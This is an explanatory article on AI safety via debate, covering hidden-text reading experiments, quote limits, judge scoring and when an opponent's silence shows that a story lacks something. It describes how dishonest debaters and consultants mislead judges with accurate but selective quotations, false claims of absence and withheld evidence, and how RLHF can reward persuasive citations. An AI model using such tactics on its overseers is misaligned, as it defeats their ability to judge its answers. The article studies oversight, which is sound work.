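# Claims of Absence and Whole-Text Conclusions in Evidence-Based AI Debate

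## How debate over a hidden text works

Debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more than the people who check their answers. Two systems, or two people standing in for them, defend opposing answers to a question, and a judge who could not have answered it alone decides between them. Researchers often test the idea with reading comprehension. The debaters have read a story, but the judge sees only their arguments and the short passages they quote. This suits questions that a single passage answers. It is less obvious how debate could work when the correct answer depends on something the story never mentions, or on the story as a whole.

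### The proposal of 2018

Developers commonly train AI systems with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare outputs and training makes the preferred kind more frequent. RLHF is only as good as these ratings, which can fail when an answer is too complicated for a person to assess or has a flaw too subtle to notice. For such tasks, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* that a second system should look for the flaw and the first should be free to reply. The person then judges the argument about the answer, which may be much easier than judging the answer itself. In the simplest version, two agents take turns making short statements, and the human picks the one who gave the most true, useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss. The method depends on what the paper calls its central claim, that "it is harder to lie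 than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, an agent trained to win has reason to tell the truth, because a capable opponent will expose its lies. Irving and colleagues add that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would pick Bali. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge had not thought of the passport or the service, but can follow each step. The agents follow one line of objection and reply instead of listing every consideration for and against each place. Irving and colleagues argue that if both agents are strong, the outcome of that line is evidence about all the lines the agents could have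 taken.

The same proposal already allows for material too large to show the judge, such as a huge image or the whole internet. The agents may reveal small parts of it, provided they cannot lie about what they reveal. Without this evidence, the judge would have nothing to check their claims against, just as two people cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever shows the coin.

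### Why experimenters hide a text

To test whether debate leads judges to the truth, an experimenter needs questions with known answers and a judge who does not know them. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) lists such requirements for experiments with human debaters, since AI systems could not yet debate in ordinary language. The wrong answer must be plausible, or the honest debater wins for uninteresting reasons. The debaters must know more than the judge, since otherwise one could just ask the judge. The judge must be able to check some facts. The full argument for the correct answer must be longer than the debate allows, because a debater who can write out a complete proof does not need an opponent. In the paper's prototype, only the debaters could see a photograph of a cat or a dog. They drew rectangles and argued about what was inside them, and at the end each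 could reveal a single pixel.

A hidden story meets most of these requirements, with quotations in place of pixels. It also lets the experimenter closely control the gap in knowledge, because the debaters have the entire text and the judge has only what they pass on. If the story is obscure fiction, general knowledge gives the judge little help. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judges' starting probabilities were between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. Earlier experiments let judges skim the text for 90 seconds, and debate did not significantly help them. Michael and colleagues suspect that those judges learned more from skimming than from the debaters, and so gave the arguments little attention.

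The gap is artificial, though, because the judge lacks only information and can otherwise reason as well as the debaters. Michael and colleagues say it is unclear how their result would carry over to larger gaps in knowledge or to gaps in reasoning skill. In a talk a year later, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) mentioned that researchers at DeepMind had tried debate on other tasks, some with a weaker language model as judge and no hidden text, without positive results.

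Most of the hidden texts come from QuALITY, a collection of 6,737 multiple-choice questions on 381 English texts. The texts average about 5,000 tokens (words and punctuation marks). Most are science fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, an archive of public-domain writing, and the rest are mainly magazine articles. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *QuALITY*, hired 22 writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, and told them to read the whole text before writing any questions. Each question has four options. Three to five other people then read the text without a time limit and answered the questions. Pang and colleagues kept a question only if a majority chose the same answer and found the question clear. In the debate experiments, "the correct answer" means the answer this process produced, so it can be wrong if the readers made mistakes.

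Michael and colleagues used only QuALITY-HARD questions about the Gutenberg stories. QuALITY-HARD is the half of the collection's questions that most people got wrong when they had 45 seconds with the text. They also excluded from their results questions that readers had rated as needing just a sentence or two of context, because a single quotation might settle such a debate. They reduced each question's four answer options to two, the correct one and the wrong one that readers most often named as the best distractor.

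### One debate, step by step

The debaters and judges were 19 people at New York University, 12 of them undergraduates on its debate team. Each debate had two debaters and one judge.

1. The judge reads the question and the two answers, and states a starting probability for each.
2. The debaters, to whom the experimenters have assigned the two answers at random, write their opening statements at the same time. Neither sees the other's. One of them (the honest debater) is defending the correct answer and the other (the dishonest debater) the wrong one, and the judge does not know which is which.
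3. The judge reads both openings and gives new probabilities. The judge may also write to the debaters, to ask a question or demand evidence, and then either ends the debate or continues it.
4. In each later round debater A writes first and debater B second, so that B can answer what A has just written. The judge again reads, updates and decides whether to go on.
5. When the judge stops, the current probabilities are the verdict. Everyone then learns the correct answer and fills in a questionnaire.

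A debater can write at most 750 characters per turn, including at most 250 characters of verified quotes. The software highlights verified quotes in yellow, so the judge knows they appear word for word in the story. Debaters can also type out or paraphrase a passage as ordinary text, but then the judge has to trust that it is accurate. If both debaters quote as much as they can, they show the judge 500 characters per round, about 1.8% of an average story of 27,700 characters. The human debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average, and by the end the judge had seen about 3.5% of the story.

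Several rules are meant to keep debates from being decided by accident. The debaters write their openings simultaneously, so neither can frame the question by speaking first, and the dishonest debater has to build a case before seeing the honest one. The judge sees neither speech in a round until both are in, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and a judge might have noticed. The character limits are based on pilot debates, in which debaters often didn't use all the space under longer limits and struggled to fit a coherent argument into shorter ones. In pilots without a judge's turn, honest debaters overestimated how convincing they had been, and the debates often ended too early.

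### The judge's score

If a debate could go on forever, the debaters could eventually quote the entire story and the gap in knowledge would disappear. The scoring rule therefore puts a price on each extra round. The judge's score is

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge finally gives to the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The best possible score is zero. A judge who gives each answer 50% and stops at once scores −1.

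One published debate illustrates the rule. In the story *Cosmic Yo-Yo*, two spacemen go to collect an asteroid and find a woman named Starre living on it. The debate question is what gave her the right to claim it. The honest debater quoted her own explanation, that under common law an asteroid below a certain size belongs to whoever is on it. The dishonest debater said that her grandfather had bought it and that she was lying to escape a marriage. The judge asked for evidence of the purchase and the lie, received no real evidence of either, and moved from 50% to 85%, then 91%, then 99% for the correct answer before stopping. The judge had continued twice, so the score was log₂(0.99) − 0.10, or about −0.11. If the judge had given 99% to the wrong answer instead, p would have been 0.01 and the score about −6.74.

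The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Michael and colleagues also prove that a judge gets the highest expected score by reporting exactly what he or she believes. The penalty for continuing is small by comparison. For a judge who is 90% sure, another round is worth the 0.05 penalty if it can be expected to raise that confidence by two percentage points. Michael and colleagues still found judges stopping too soon, and suggest that the scoring may not have accounted for the effort of judging another round.

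A debater's score is log₂ of the probability that the judge finally assigns to that debater's answer, with no penalty for length. A penalty would have given a debater who expected to lose a reason to lose quickly. None of these scores affected pay. Judges earned an hourly wage, and the experimenters relied on leaderboards to motivate participants.

### Consultancy, and two ways of measuring success

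A high rate of correct verdicts does not by itself show that the opposing debater helped, since one well-informed person and some quotations might have been enough. Michael and colleagues therefore compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the correct answer half the time and the wrong one the other half. The consultant gets 1,500 characters a turn and 500 characters of verified quotes, so the judge receives as much per round as two debaters would supply. The rest of the setup stays close to the debate. They describe consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, where one person also has to rate a single system that may be misleading them. It is harsher than ordinary RLHF because the consultant, by design, argues for a falsehood half the time.

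Two published transcripts, chosen to bring out the contrast between debate and consultancy, cover the question of why a Soviet spy named Pashkov sells arms to two Cubans in *The Cool War*. The correct answer is that he wanted scapegoats for a scheme of his own. In the debate, the honest debater quoted the line in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car, and after three rounds the judge was 99% sure of the correct answer. In the consultancy, a consultant with no opponent defended the wrong answer in eleven speeches and never mentioned the stolen car, even when the judge asked for evidence favouring the other side. That judge ended 60% sure of the wrong answer. The two transcripts carry no statistical weight, but they illustrate how an opponent who knows the text has a reason to quote passages that the other side would rather leave out.

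Such experiments measure two quantities. Truth's advantage is judge accuracy minus 50% when each of the two answers has a debater. The gain from debate is judge accuracy with debate minus judge accuracy in a comparison condition such as consultancy. Michael and colleagues report 84% accuracy for human debate and 74% for human consultancy, so truth's advantage is 34 percentage points and the gain from debate is 10.

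Debate's gain over consultancy can change separately from truth's advantage in debate. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy, so truth kept a 28-point advantage over chance while the gain vanished. Michael and colleagues think this was partly because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, which made its consultancies easier to see through. Harder questions could have the opposite effect. If they hurt consultancy more than debate, the gain would grow even as truth's advantage shrank, and a reader who looked only at the gain would conclude that debate works well on hard questions.

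### Three questions about a story

One sentence of the story is enough to answer the question about Starre's asteroid, and it fits easily into a single turn. The honest debater finds that sentence and quotes it so the judge can read it.

Pang and colleagues print another question from their collection, which asks what "isn't a reason" for a narrator's scepticism about a character named Gorb. The options are that Gorb looked just like an Earthling, that he asked for too much money, that he had no proof, and that the narrator had never heard of Wazzenazz. Three of these are supposed to be the narrator's reasons, and a debater could look for a passage to support each. The correct answer is the one that is not. Unless the story explicitly rules it out, the honest debater has no line to highlight and must argue that the narrator never gives this reason, to a judge who has not read the story.

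Pang and colleagues also give the example "What is the tone like throughout the story?" Debaters have many passages to quote, but 250 characters of quotation show only the tone of the quoted text, and the dishonest debater can search the same 5,000 words for a passage that sounds different.

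## What a short quotation can and cannot prove

Whether a quotation can settle a question depends on the claim a debater has to prove. A claim about a text is *quote-provable* if some set of passages from the text, together no longer than the quote limit, would prove it whatever the rest of the text says. This means the claim must be true of every possible text that contains those passages word for word. If it is false of even one such text, the passages may still be good evidence, but a judge who has seen nothing else cannot rule out that the claim is false of the real text.

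A claim C is quote-provable in a text T under a limit L if T contains a set of passages Q, of total length at most L, such that C is true of every text that contains Q. A claim that needs 400 characters of quotation is therefore quote-provable under a limit of 500 characters but not under a limit of 250. The definition requires only that the passages exist, so a debater may still overlook them or have reasons to leave them out.

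### Five claims about one story

Imagine a story about a freighter, the *Orsola*, whose captain, Harrow, turns back halfway to Titan.

The easiest claim to prove is that the story says something in particular, such as that Harrow served in the navy. The debater quotes "Harrow had served nine years in the navy before he bought the *Orsola*," which takes about 70 characters. Every text that contains this sentence says that he served in the navy.

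Suppose a debater claims that a story never says why a character left the military. The debater can quote a dozen sentences about his past, but the story could still describe his court martial on the last page. Raising the quote limit does not help until it covers the whole story, and even then the judge has to know that nothing is missing.

A count or a superlative combines a claim of presence with a claim of absence. Suppose the debater claims that lieutenant is the highest rank any woman on the ship holds. "Lieutenant Varga took her place at the chart table" shows that one woman is a lieutenant, but the debater is also claiming that no woman ranks above her, which is a claim of absence. Sometimes the author addresses the absence directly. A line like "Varga was the only woman aboard" would come close to settling the matter, though a later chapter could still reveal another woman on the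 ship.

Other claims rest on many hints. Suppose the story implies, but never states, that Harrow suspects Varga of selling the ship's charts. He starts locking the chart drawer, takes over her night watches and asks the cook where she goes in port. A debater who quotes a dozen such passages of 150 characters each needs 1,800 characters, or eight turns at 250 characters a turn. Even the full dozen would not prove the claim, because another passage might show that Harrow locks the drawer to keep the cook out. The claim does not meet the definition, both because the evidence is too long and because the rest of the story could outweigh it.

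The last kind is a reading of a motive or a theme, such as the claim that Harrow turns back out of guilt. If he tells the ship's owners "I was afraid, that's all," the quotation proves that he says so, but a reader may reasonably think he is hiding something. Short passages can support readings like this. *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which a language model receives a whole book and a piece of criticism with its quotation blanked out. The model has to find the missing passage, at most five consecutive sentences, that supports the critic's argument. But a critic who thinks Harrow felt guilty and a critic who thinks he was frightened could each find a supporting passage, so finding one does not show which reading is right.

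### Proving and refuting

A single passage can prove that a story says X, and so refute the claim that it never does, but only the whole text can prove that the story never says X.

In a debate about a story, if the correct answer is that the story says X, the honest debater can win with one quotation, and the dishonest debater has nothing to quote that would show X is missing. If the correct answer is that the story never says X, neither debater has a quotation that settles the question, and the dishonest debater must rely on misreading a passage that says something else.

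Quoting three instances can prove that a text contains "at least three" of something, but "at most three" is a claim of absence because it means there is no fourth. Proportions are harder to prove by quotation than either kind of count. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022) gives the example that less than 30% of Wikipedia articles about plants contain the word "foam". No single article can prove or refute this.

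| Claim | Can a few passages prove it? | Can a few passages refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| The story mentions Harrow's time in the navy | Yes | No |
| The story never says why he left | No | Yes |
| The story reports at least three deaths | Yes, three passages | No |
| The story reports at most three deaths | No | Yes, four passages |
| The story reports exactly three deaths | No | Only if it reports more than three |
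| Fewer than 30% of the scenes take place on the bridge | No | No |

### When a genuine quotation loses its force

The table covers what the story says or reports. What happens in the story is harder to prove, because a later passage can change the meaning of an earlier one. Suppose the debater who argues for guilt quotes "Harrow read the widow's letter twice and wept." The opponent replies with another genuine line: "Harrow could weep whenever it suited him, and no inspector had ever seen through it." The first quotation is still accurate, but it no longer shows much about what Harrow feels. A third passage, in which he reads the letter again alone in his cabin, could make the weeping seem sincere again. The exchange may end before the debaters have quoted everything relevant.

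Checking quotations for accuracy does not remove this problem. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran debates between language models over the same kind of stories. They too marked verified quotes and told the judge to trust only those. But the judge cannot learn from the mark what the paragraph before the quote contains or what the story reveals ten pages later.

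Read strictly, the definition therefore admits few claims about the events of a story, since a narrator can lie and a scene can turn out to be a dream. In the debate about Starre's asteroid, for example, her explanation of the law proved only that she gave it, and the judge believed her because no evidence of a lie turned up. A plain statement that nothing else in the text casts doubt on is usually as close to proof as fiction gets, and it seems reasonable to treat it as settled in practice. But this relies on the absence of a contrary passage, and the judge cannot see that absence either.

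### How much of a story a debate can show

Two debaters who together quote 500 characters a round would need 56 rounds to show all of an average story (27,700 / 500 = 55.4). This assumes that they divide the story between them and never quote a line twice, which a dishonest debater has no reason to agree to. An honest debater alone would need 111 turns. Michael and colleagues report that their human debaters showed 362 new characters per round, a pace at which the whole story would take 77 rounds.

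The judge's score makes such a debate pointless long before that. A perfect score is only one point better than an immediate coin flip, and each decision to continue subtracts 0.05 points. By the twentieth round the judge has continued 19 times, lost 0.95 points, and seen at most 10,000 characters, or 36% of the story. After one more round the loss is a full point, so even a judge who is then certain of the correct answer does no better than the coin flip. Seeing all 56 rounds would subtract 2.75 points, so a judge who ended certain of the correct answer would score the same as one who stopped immediately with only 15% on it.

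Khan and colleagues limit each debater's speech to 150 words in each of three rounds. The stories have a median length of about 7,000 tokens, so if both debaters only quoted, the judge would see 900 words, very roughly a seventh of a typical story.

Suppose that one sentence decides the question and that a debate reveals a random 3.5% of the story, the average share that judges saw in the human debates. The sample will include that sentence about 3.5% of the time. A judge who recognizes it whenever it appears and otherwise tosses a coin will be right about 52% of the time (0.035 + 0.965 × 0.5). If the question needs two separate sentences, the sample will contain both about 0.1% of the time. The actual judges did far better than 52%, so the quotations they saw, which were chosen by people who had read the story and wanted to win, must have been much more useful than random ones.

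Showing more text does not make up for poor selection. Human consultants quoted more per round than pairs of debaters did (402 new characters against 362), but their judges, who saw 5.8% of the story, were right less often than debate judges. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, whose quotations were genuine but left that evidence out.

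Short quotations are weak evidence that a story never says X, even when they are chosen at random. Suppose a judge thinks it equally likely that the story never says X and that it says X in exactly one place. A random 3.5% of the text will miss that place 96.5% of the time, so finding no X in the sample should raise the judge's confidence that the story never says X only from 50% to about 51%. A random 36% would raise it only to 61%. If the passages instead come from a debater arguing that X is absent, they will leave X out whether or not the story contains it, and the judge learns nothing from them. An opponent with the whole text and a reason to find X can change this, as the next section discusses.

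### Research on answers backed by quotations

Outside debate, developers have attached quotations to AI answers for several years, so that readers can check a passage instead of a whole source. In *WebGPT*, an early example, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a version of the language model GPT-3 to browse the web, collect extracts and write answers that cited them. They then trained it further on people's comparisons of its answers, as in RLHF, but warned that this rewards a model for choosing references that raters find convincing, whether or not they represent the evidence fairly. They suggested debate as one remedy, with models trained to look for evidence on both sides of a claim.

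Menick and colleagues built a similar system, GopherCite, and required its quotations to match the source exactly. Raters judged its answers plausible and supported for 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set that asked for explanations. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, they judged 59% of the answers plausible and supported, but only 22% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, for example, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan.

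Menick and colleagues point out that a truthful system would have struggled with this question too. If no web page states that Red Bull cannot make people grow wings, there is nothing to quote in support of the true answer. The system did better when asked how much of our brain we use, because someone had written an article debunking the myth that it is 10%. So whether a quotation can support a true denial depends partly on whether anyone has written the denial down. Fiction writers rarely state what does not happen in their stories.

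Models now have more trouble fully supporting a claim with a quotation than copying the quotation accurately. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) reports that the strongest models of the time could usually quote evidence reliably from a document they had been given. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 222 clinical questions that four medical guidelines could answer, and told them to back each claim with a verbatim quotation. Claude Opus 5 attached an accurate quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%.

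Most quotations that didn't fully support their answers left out a detail. One answer recommended low-dose aspirin in pregnancy from the twelfth week, but its quotation recommended the aspirin without mentioning the week. Quotations very rarely contradicted the answers outright. Another language model judged whether the support was full, but it agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample of 70 cases.

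Zhang and colleagues then had that model search the guideline sections each system had already read for the missing evidence. Including the claims for which it found support raised Claude Opus 5's figure from 37.1% to 85.1%. Most of the incomplete claims therefore had support that the system had read but not shown. In a debate, an opponent could point out the gap and the judge could ask for the missing passage. That would help with claims that some passage supports, but not with a claim of absence, for which no better passage exists.

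The number of quotations that count as adequate also depends on the standard. By one measure in *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written research summaries, a citation is precise if the source supports at least one claim in the sentence, so a half-invented sentence can pass. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes an earlier audit of commercial search engines that write their own answers. The audit used a stricter test and found that citations fully supported only about half the sentences. The rules in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) are stricter still. Software discards any quotation that is not one continuous stretch of the cited passage. A separate model must then confirm that it has checked the context and that the quotations cover the whole claim.

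Checking context is meant to catch quotations that are accurate but misleading. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) prompts language models that judge evidence to give a separate verdict when a claim is literally true but omits context that would change the impression, and reports that the models underuse such verdicts. This is a concern for debates judged by a language model, because the dishonest debater's best quotation may be accurate but misleading.

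*LLMpedia* (2026) instructs its checking model to label a claim "insufficient", never "refuted", when the evidence does not mention it. Without this rule, a naive checker confuses the two labels and reports too many claims as false. Evidence that does not mention a subject also gives little support to a negative claim about it. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes an AI-written paper which stated that earlier methods had not tested a particular point. The abstracts of four related works were available, but none settled whether someone had run the test, so the automated and human checks both left the claim as unverifiable.

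Saying that a source does not support a claim is itself a claim of absence. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) warns that a checker who reads only the opening part of each cited passage will judge several times too many citations unsupported, because the support often comes later in the passage.

*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) explains when silence justifies a "no". The evidence must be complete, and its scope must include everything the question asks about. In the paper's example, the question is whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title. If the phrase is missing from a full index of the conference, the answer is no. If it is missing from the top 20 search results, or from a full index of the main track alone, the answer is unknown. In a debate over a hidden story, the debaters have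 the equivalent of the full index, and the judge has something like the search results.

Min and colleagues tested three fairly small language models on pairs of cases that contained the same facts and differed only in how much the evidence covered. With a plain prompt, the models answered "no" in 37% to 76% of the cases where the right answer was "unknown". They did worst when the wording only hinted at whether a record was complete, handling complete records correctly at least 82% of the time but partial ones at most 28% of the time. When the record's completeness was explicit, and the prompt stated the rule and asked for step-by-step reasoning, they got about 95% or more of the pairs right. A judge who knows that the quotations are excerpts is closer to this easier case, and larger models may do better anyway. Still, a judge could see no sign of X in a handful of quotations and wrongly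 conclude that the story never mentions it.

Menick and colleagues had already considered how a system might support a negative claim such as "No US President was ever an AI researcher". Supporting it with quotations alone would mean listing every president's occupations. They suggested debate instead, in which the claim counts as supported if an adversary fails to produce evidence against it. For claims about proportions, like the one about plants and foam, they thought stronger protocols would be necessary.

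## Claims that a text never says something

Menick and colleagues' suggestion, that an adversary should test negative claims, rests on a short argument. Suppose a debater says that the story of the *Orsola* never explains why Harrow left the navy. The judge can reason as follows:

1. If the story explained why he left, the opponent would quote the passage.
2. The opponent has not quoted any such passage.
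3. So the story does not explain why he left.

Suppose a debater claims that a text never says something. If the opponent would have quoted any passage that says it, and has quoted none, then the claim must be true. The judge can reread the debate to check that the opponent quoted none. That the opponent would have quoted such a passage is a prediction, which holds only if the opponent can find the passage, wants to quote it, and has the room and another turn to do so, and the judge then recognizes what it shows. A short quotation cannot prove an absence, but it can refute a false claim of absence, so the judge leaves the search to the opponent, who would gain from a refutation.

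### What an opponent's silence is worth

Let d be the chance that, if the passage exists, the opponent produces it and the judge recognizes it. Suppose the judge starts with even odds that it exists, and that an opponent with nothing to quote never convinces the judge otherwise. Now picture 200 debates, 100 about stories that contain the passage and 100 about stories that lack it. The opponent is silent (produces no passage, however much else he or she writes) in all 100 debates where there is nothing to quote, and in 100(1 − d) of the others. The share of silent debates in which the passage really is absent is therefore

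P(absent | silence) = 100 / (100 + 100(1 − d)) = 1 / (2 − d)

If d is 0.9, the opponent is silent in 110 debates and the passage is absent in 100 of them, so the judge should be 91% sure that it is absent. This falls to 67% if d is 0.5, and to 50% if d is 0, when the judge learns nothing from the silence. For a random excerpt, d is the share of the story it covers, so a random 3.5% of the story gives 51%.

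A judge who doesn't start at even odds can use a more general version. If a is the judge's starting probability that the passage is absent, then after silence it becomes

a / (a + (1 − a)(1 − d))

An opponent's silence multiplies the odds of absence by 1 / (1 − d), which is ten when d is 0.9. The judge's final confidence also depends on the starting estimate. Most stories that mention a man leaving the navy probably go on to say why, so a judge might begin only 20% sure that this one doesn't. Silence from an opponent with d = 0.9 would then raise that to 71%, compared with 91% for a judge who began at 50%.

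High values of d are also harder to reach than they look. The opponent must find the passage, choose to quote it, and have space for it, and the judge must then recognize it. If each step has a 90% chance of succeeding once the previous ones have, d is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and the judge can be only 74% confident when the opponent stays silent. For the judge to be 95% sure, d must be about 0.95, which requires each step to succeed nearly 99% of the time.

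A second round of silence is further evidence of absence if the opponent's failures to find the passage are independent. With d = 0.5 in each round, the combined d is 0.75, which raises the judge's confidence from 67% to 80%. But a debater who missed the passage on a first reading may well miss it again, and then the extra round adds little.

The formula also assumes that the judge never mistakes an irrelevant passage for a real counter-quote. Suppose a debater with no real counter-quote can pass off a near miss 20% of the time. With d = 0.9, a judge who sees an apparent counter-quote should be only 82% sure that the claim of absence is false (0.9 / 1.1), down from 100% without such mistakes. If the opponent quotes nothing, the judge should be 89% sure that the claim is true (0.8 / 0.9), down from 91%. The mistakes therefore reduce the judge's confidence more when the opponent quotes something.

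### Whether the opponent would quote the passage

A passage that refutes a claim of absence exists only if the claim is false. If the answer to the question depends on that claim, the dishonest debater makes it and the honest debater has to refute it. So d mostly measures how well honest debaters find and present evidence.

They do this less reliably than one might expect of people who have the whole story. Michael and colleagues reviewed the human debates that judges got wrong and found that in 46% of them the honest debater had not presented important evidence when it was needed. Judges got 16% of debates wrong, so this happened in at least 7% of all debates, and perhaps in more, since nobody tagged the debates that judges got right. These figures cover evidence of every kind, and the rate for claims of absence may be higher or lower. Searching the story for "navy" is easy, but the answer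 might be in a sentence about "the service" or in a remark by Harrow's sister that never names his old job. A claim of absence means that the text neither states nor implies something, so the opponent has to catch the hints too.

The scoring rule gives debaters a reason to refute each other, but they don't always do so. One debate about *The Princess and the Physicist* asked how widely a people called the Uxen had spread through the galaxy. One debater argued that they lived on a single planet and told the judge that there was no evidence for the alternative. The opponent replied by asking the judge to consider "voting for me because it would make me happy". The judge went to 99% for the single planet, which was correct, but could not have known whether the opponent had searched the story and found nothing or had simply lost interest. In 21% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest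 debater had failed to respond to the other side's arguments, so treating a lack of response as an admission can mislead.

An opponent may also withhold a passage that refutes a claim of absence if the passage would refute their own answer too. In the debate about *Rx*, discussed below, one debater had this reason to withhold a passage but quoted it anyway.

A judge can learn nothing from an opponent's silence about a claim if the opponent had no chance to reply. Because the openings are simultaneous, a claim of absence in an opening is untested when the judge first reads it. If the judge stops there, d is 0. Judges had stopped after a single round in 25% of the debates they got wrong. Even in a longer debate, the claims in debater B's last speech are untested, because debater A can reply only if the judge continues.

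An honest debater can also run out of space to refute claims of absence. A sentence such as "The story never mentions his family" takes about 40 characters, while a counter-quote with enough context to be clear might take 80 or more. A dishonest debater could make six such claims in a third of one turn. With 250 characters of verified quotes, the honest debater could refute about three, and a judge would be wrong to take silence on the rest as confirmation. Asking the debater which claim matters most would help, as would giving each unanswered claim less weight when there are many.

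The last step depends on the judge. In 38% of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had missed a clear argument by the honest debater. Judges must be equally alert to quotations that prove less than the debater says. In a debate about *Stalemate in Space*, one debater claimed that only Perat and Evelyn were on a balcony when a prisoner was shot, so Evelyn must have fired. The opponent insisted that another woman had fired, and quoted a later line in which Perat mentions a woman prisoner. The judge noticed that this line did not place her on the balcony, found the other side's proof better, and ended 99% sure. The judge had assessed the quotation correctly, but the verdict was wrong because the disputed scene didn't decide the question. According to Michael and colleagues, the debater with the correct answer had lied about the story and lost because the other debater exposed the lie.

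### Arguments from ignorance in philosophy and law

Philosophers have long distrusted this kind of reasoning. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), John Locke described how people in a dispute demand that their opponent either accept a proof or offer a better one. He called this the *argumentum ad ignorantiam*, or argument from ignorance, and objected that failing to think of a better argument does not show that the other side is right. His objection applies to debate, since a weak opponent will fail to answer false claims as well as true ones.

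Logic textbooks often list the argument from ignorance as a fallacy, but some philosophers defend it under certain conditions. Douglas Walton's *Arguments from Ignorance* (1996) treats it as reasonable when people would know of a thing if it were true. A departures board that shows no flight to Oslo is good evidence that there is none, because the board is complete, like the full conference index in Min and colleagues' example. A tourist who has never heard of such a flight has much weaker evidence. The disagreement between Locke's warning and Walton's defence is about the first statement in the judge's argument, and the formula above makes it a matter of degree. Opponents range from those like the tourist, with d near 0, to those like the departures board, with d near 1.

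Courts face the same problem when one side would have to prove a negative. Common-law systems distinguish the burden of persuading the jury from the burden of producing evidence. A party that must prove a fact has to produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it. If it doesn't, the judge can rule against it without a trial. In *Celotex v. Catrett* (1986), a widow sued an asbestos company over her husband's death. The US Supreme Court held that the company did not have to prove that he had never been exposed to its products. It could instead point out that she lacked evidence of exposure, as long as she had had adequate time to look for it. The extra turn in a debate serves the same purpose as that condition.

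The legal rule determines which party loses when evidence is missing, and a court can apply it without believing that the exposure never happened. But a debate judge has to report a probability. An older remark by Lord Mansfield in *Blatch v Archer* (1774) is closer to what the judge needs. He advised weighing evidence by what one side had the power to produce and the other had the power to contradict.

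Michael and colleagues compare debate with litigation and list critics' complaints about adversarial trials. Several of these complaints suggest that an advocate's silence may be weak evidence of absence. Lawyers differ in skill, prosecutors often have more money and better access to evidence than defendants, and advocates can keep much of their evidence secret before trial to surprise the other side. Debate over a hidden text avoids some of these problems because both debaters have the whole text and copies of one AI model can argue both sides. Michael and colleagues still consider it an open question whether weighing two hostile versions of the facts leads to the truth in the limit.

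### Three published transcripts

The debate about Starre's asteroid in *Cosmic Yo-Yo* contains a false claim of absence. The dishonest debater said in the opening that there was "no indication in the story of the asteroid's size" or of its relevance to who owned it. The honest debater had already refuted this in the opening by quoting Starre's explanation of the law, and the judge asked the dishonest debater to respond to it.

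The dishonest debater then retreated to a narrower claim of absence, that nobody else in the story confirmed Starre's account, and insisted that she was lying. The honest debater had no quotation to refute this and answered with another claim of absence, that nothing in the story suggested a lie. The dishonest debater then had a full turn to supply the evidence the judge had requested but supplied none, and the judge made a final move from 91% to 99%.

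In that last step the odds rose nearly tenfold, from about 10 to 1 to 99 to 1. If silence alone caused the rise, the judge put d at about 0.9. But the honest debater also added another quotation in that round, which may explain part of the rise. A d of 0.9 is plausible for a direct question about a short story, although the judge had no way to measure it.

In a consultancy on the story *The Desert and the Stars*, the judge had to choose the highest position of authority that the reader learns any woman holds on the planet Flamme. The options were "Servant", which was correct, and "Farmer". The consultant defended "Servant" by quoting four passages about female slaves and serving maids. These passages prove that the story has women servants, but not that it has no woman farmer. The judge asked whether the story mentioned farmers at all.

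The consultant answered no, quoted what it said was the only line that mentioned farms, and offered to paste the whole story over five rounds. This raised the judge's confidence from 50% to 82%, and the judge accepted the offer. The consultant then had to withdraw it because it had mistaken the story's 6,500 words for 6,500 characters. Instead, it quoted two longer passages about growing crops. Neither mentioned a woman, but they showed that the earlier quotation was not the only relevant one.

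The judge ended 98% sure of the correct answer but remarked that "for all i know key ev could have been left out". That doubt was reasonable, because a consultant defending "Servant" would have had no reason to quote a woman farmer if one had appeared on another page. By the formula, then, the consultant's failure to mention one was no evidence that the story had none. In a debate, someone defending "Farmer" would have searched the story for one.

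In feedback sessions, Michael and colleagues and their participants noted that a dishonest consultant who is asked for evidence for the opposite answer "can lie by simply saying that there is none in the text". They added that it can be better to supply a little evidence, since a judge might wonder why the question writer offered an answer that nothing in the text supported. When a human consultant defended the wrong answer, judges chose it 40% of the time.

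An honest consultant may have no way to prove that nothing has been left out. With GPT-4 as the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended the correct one. Michael and colleagues suggest that catching a lie gives the judge a strong signal, whereas a judge who catches no lie may still have doubts.

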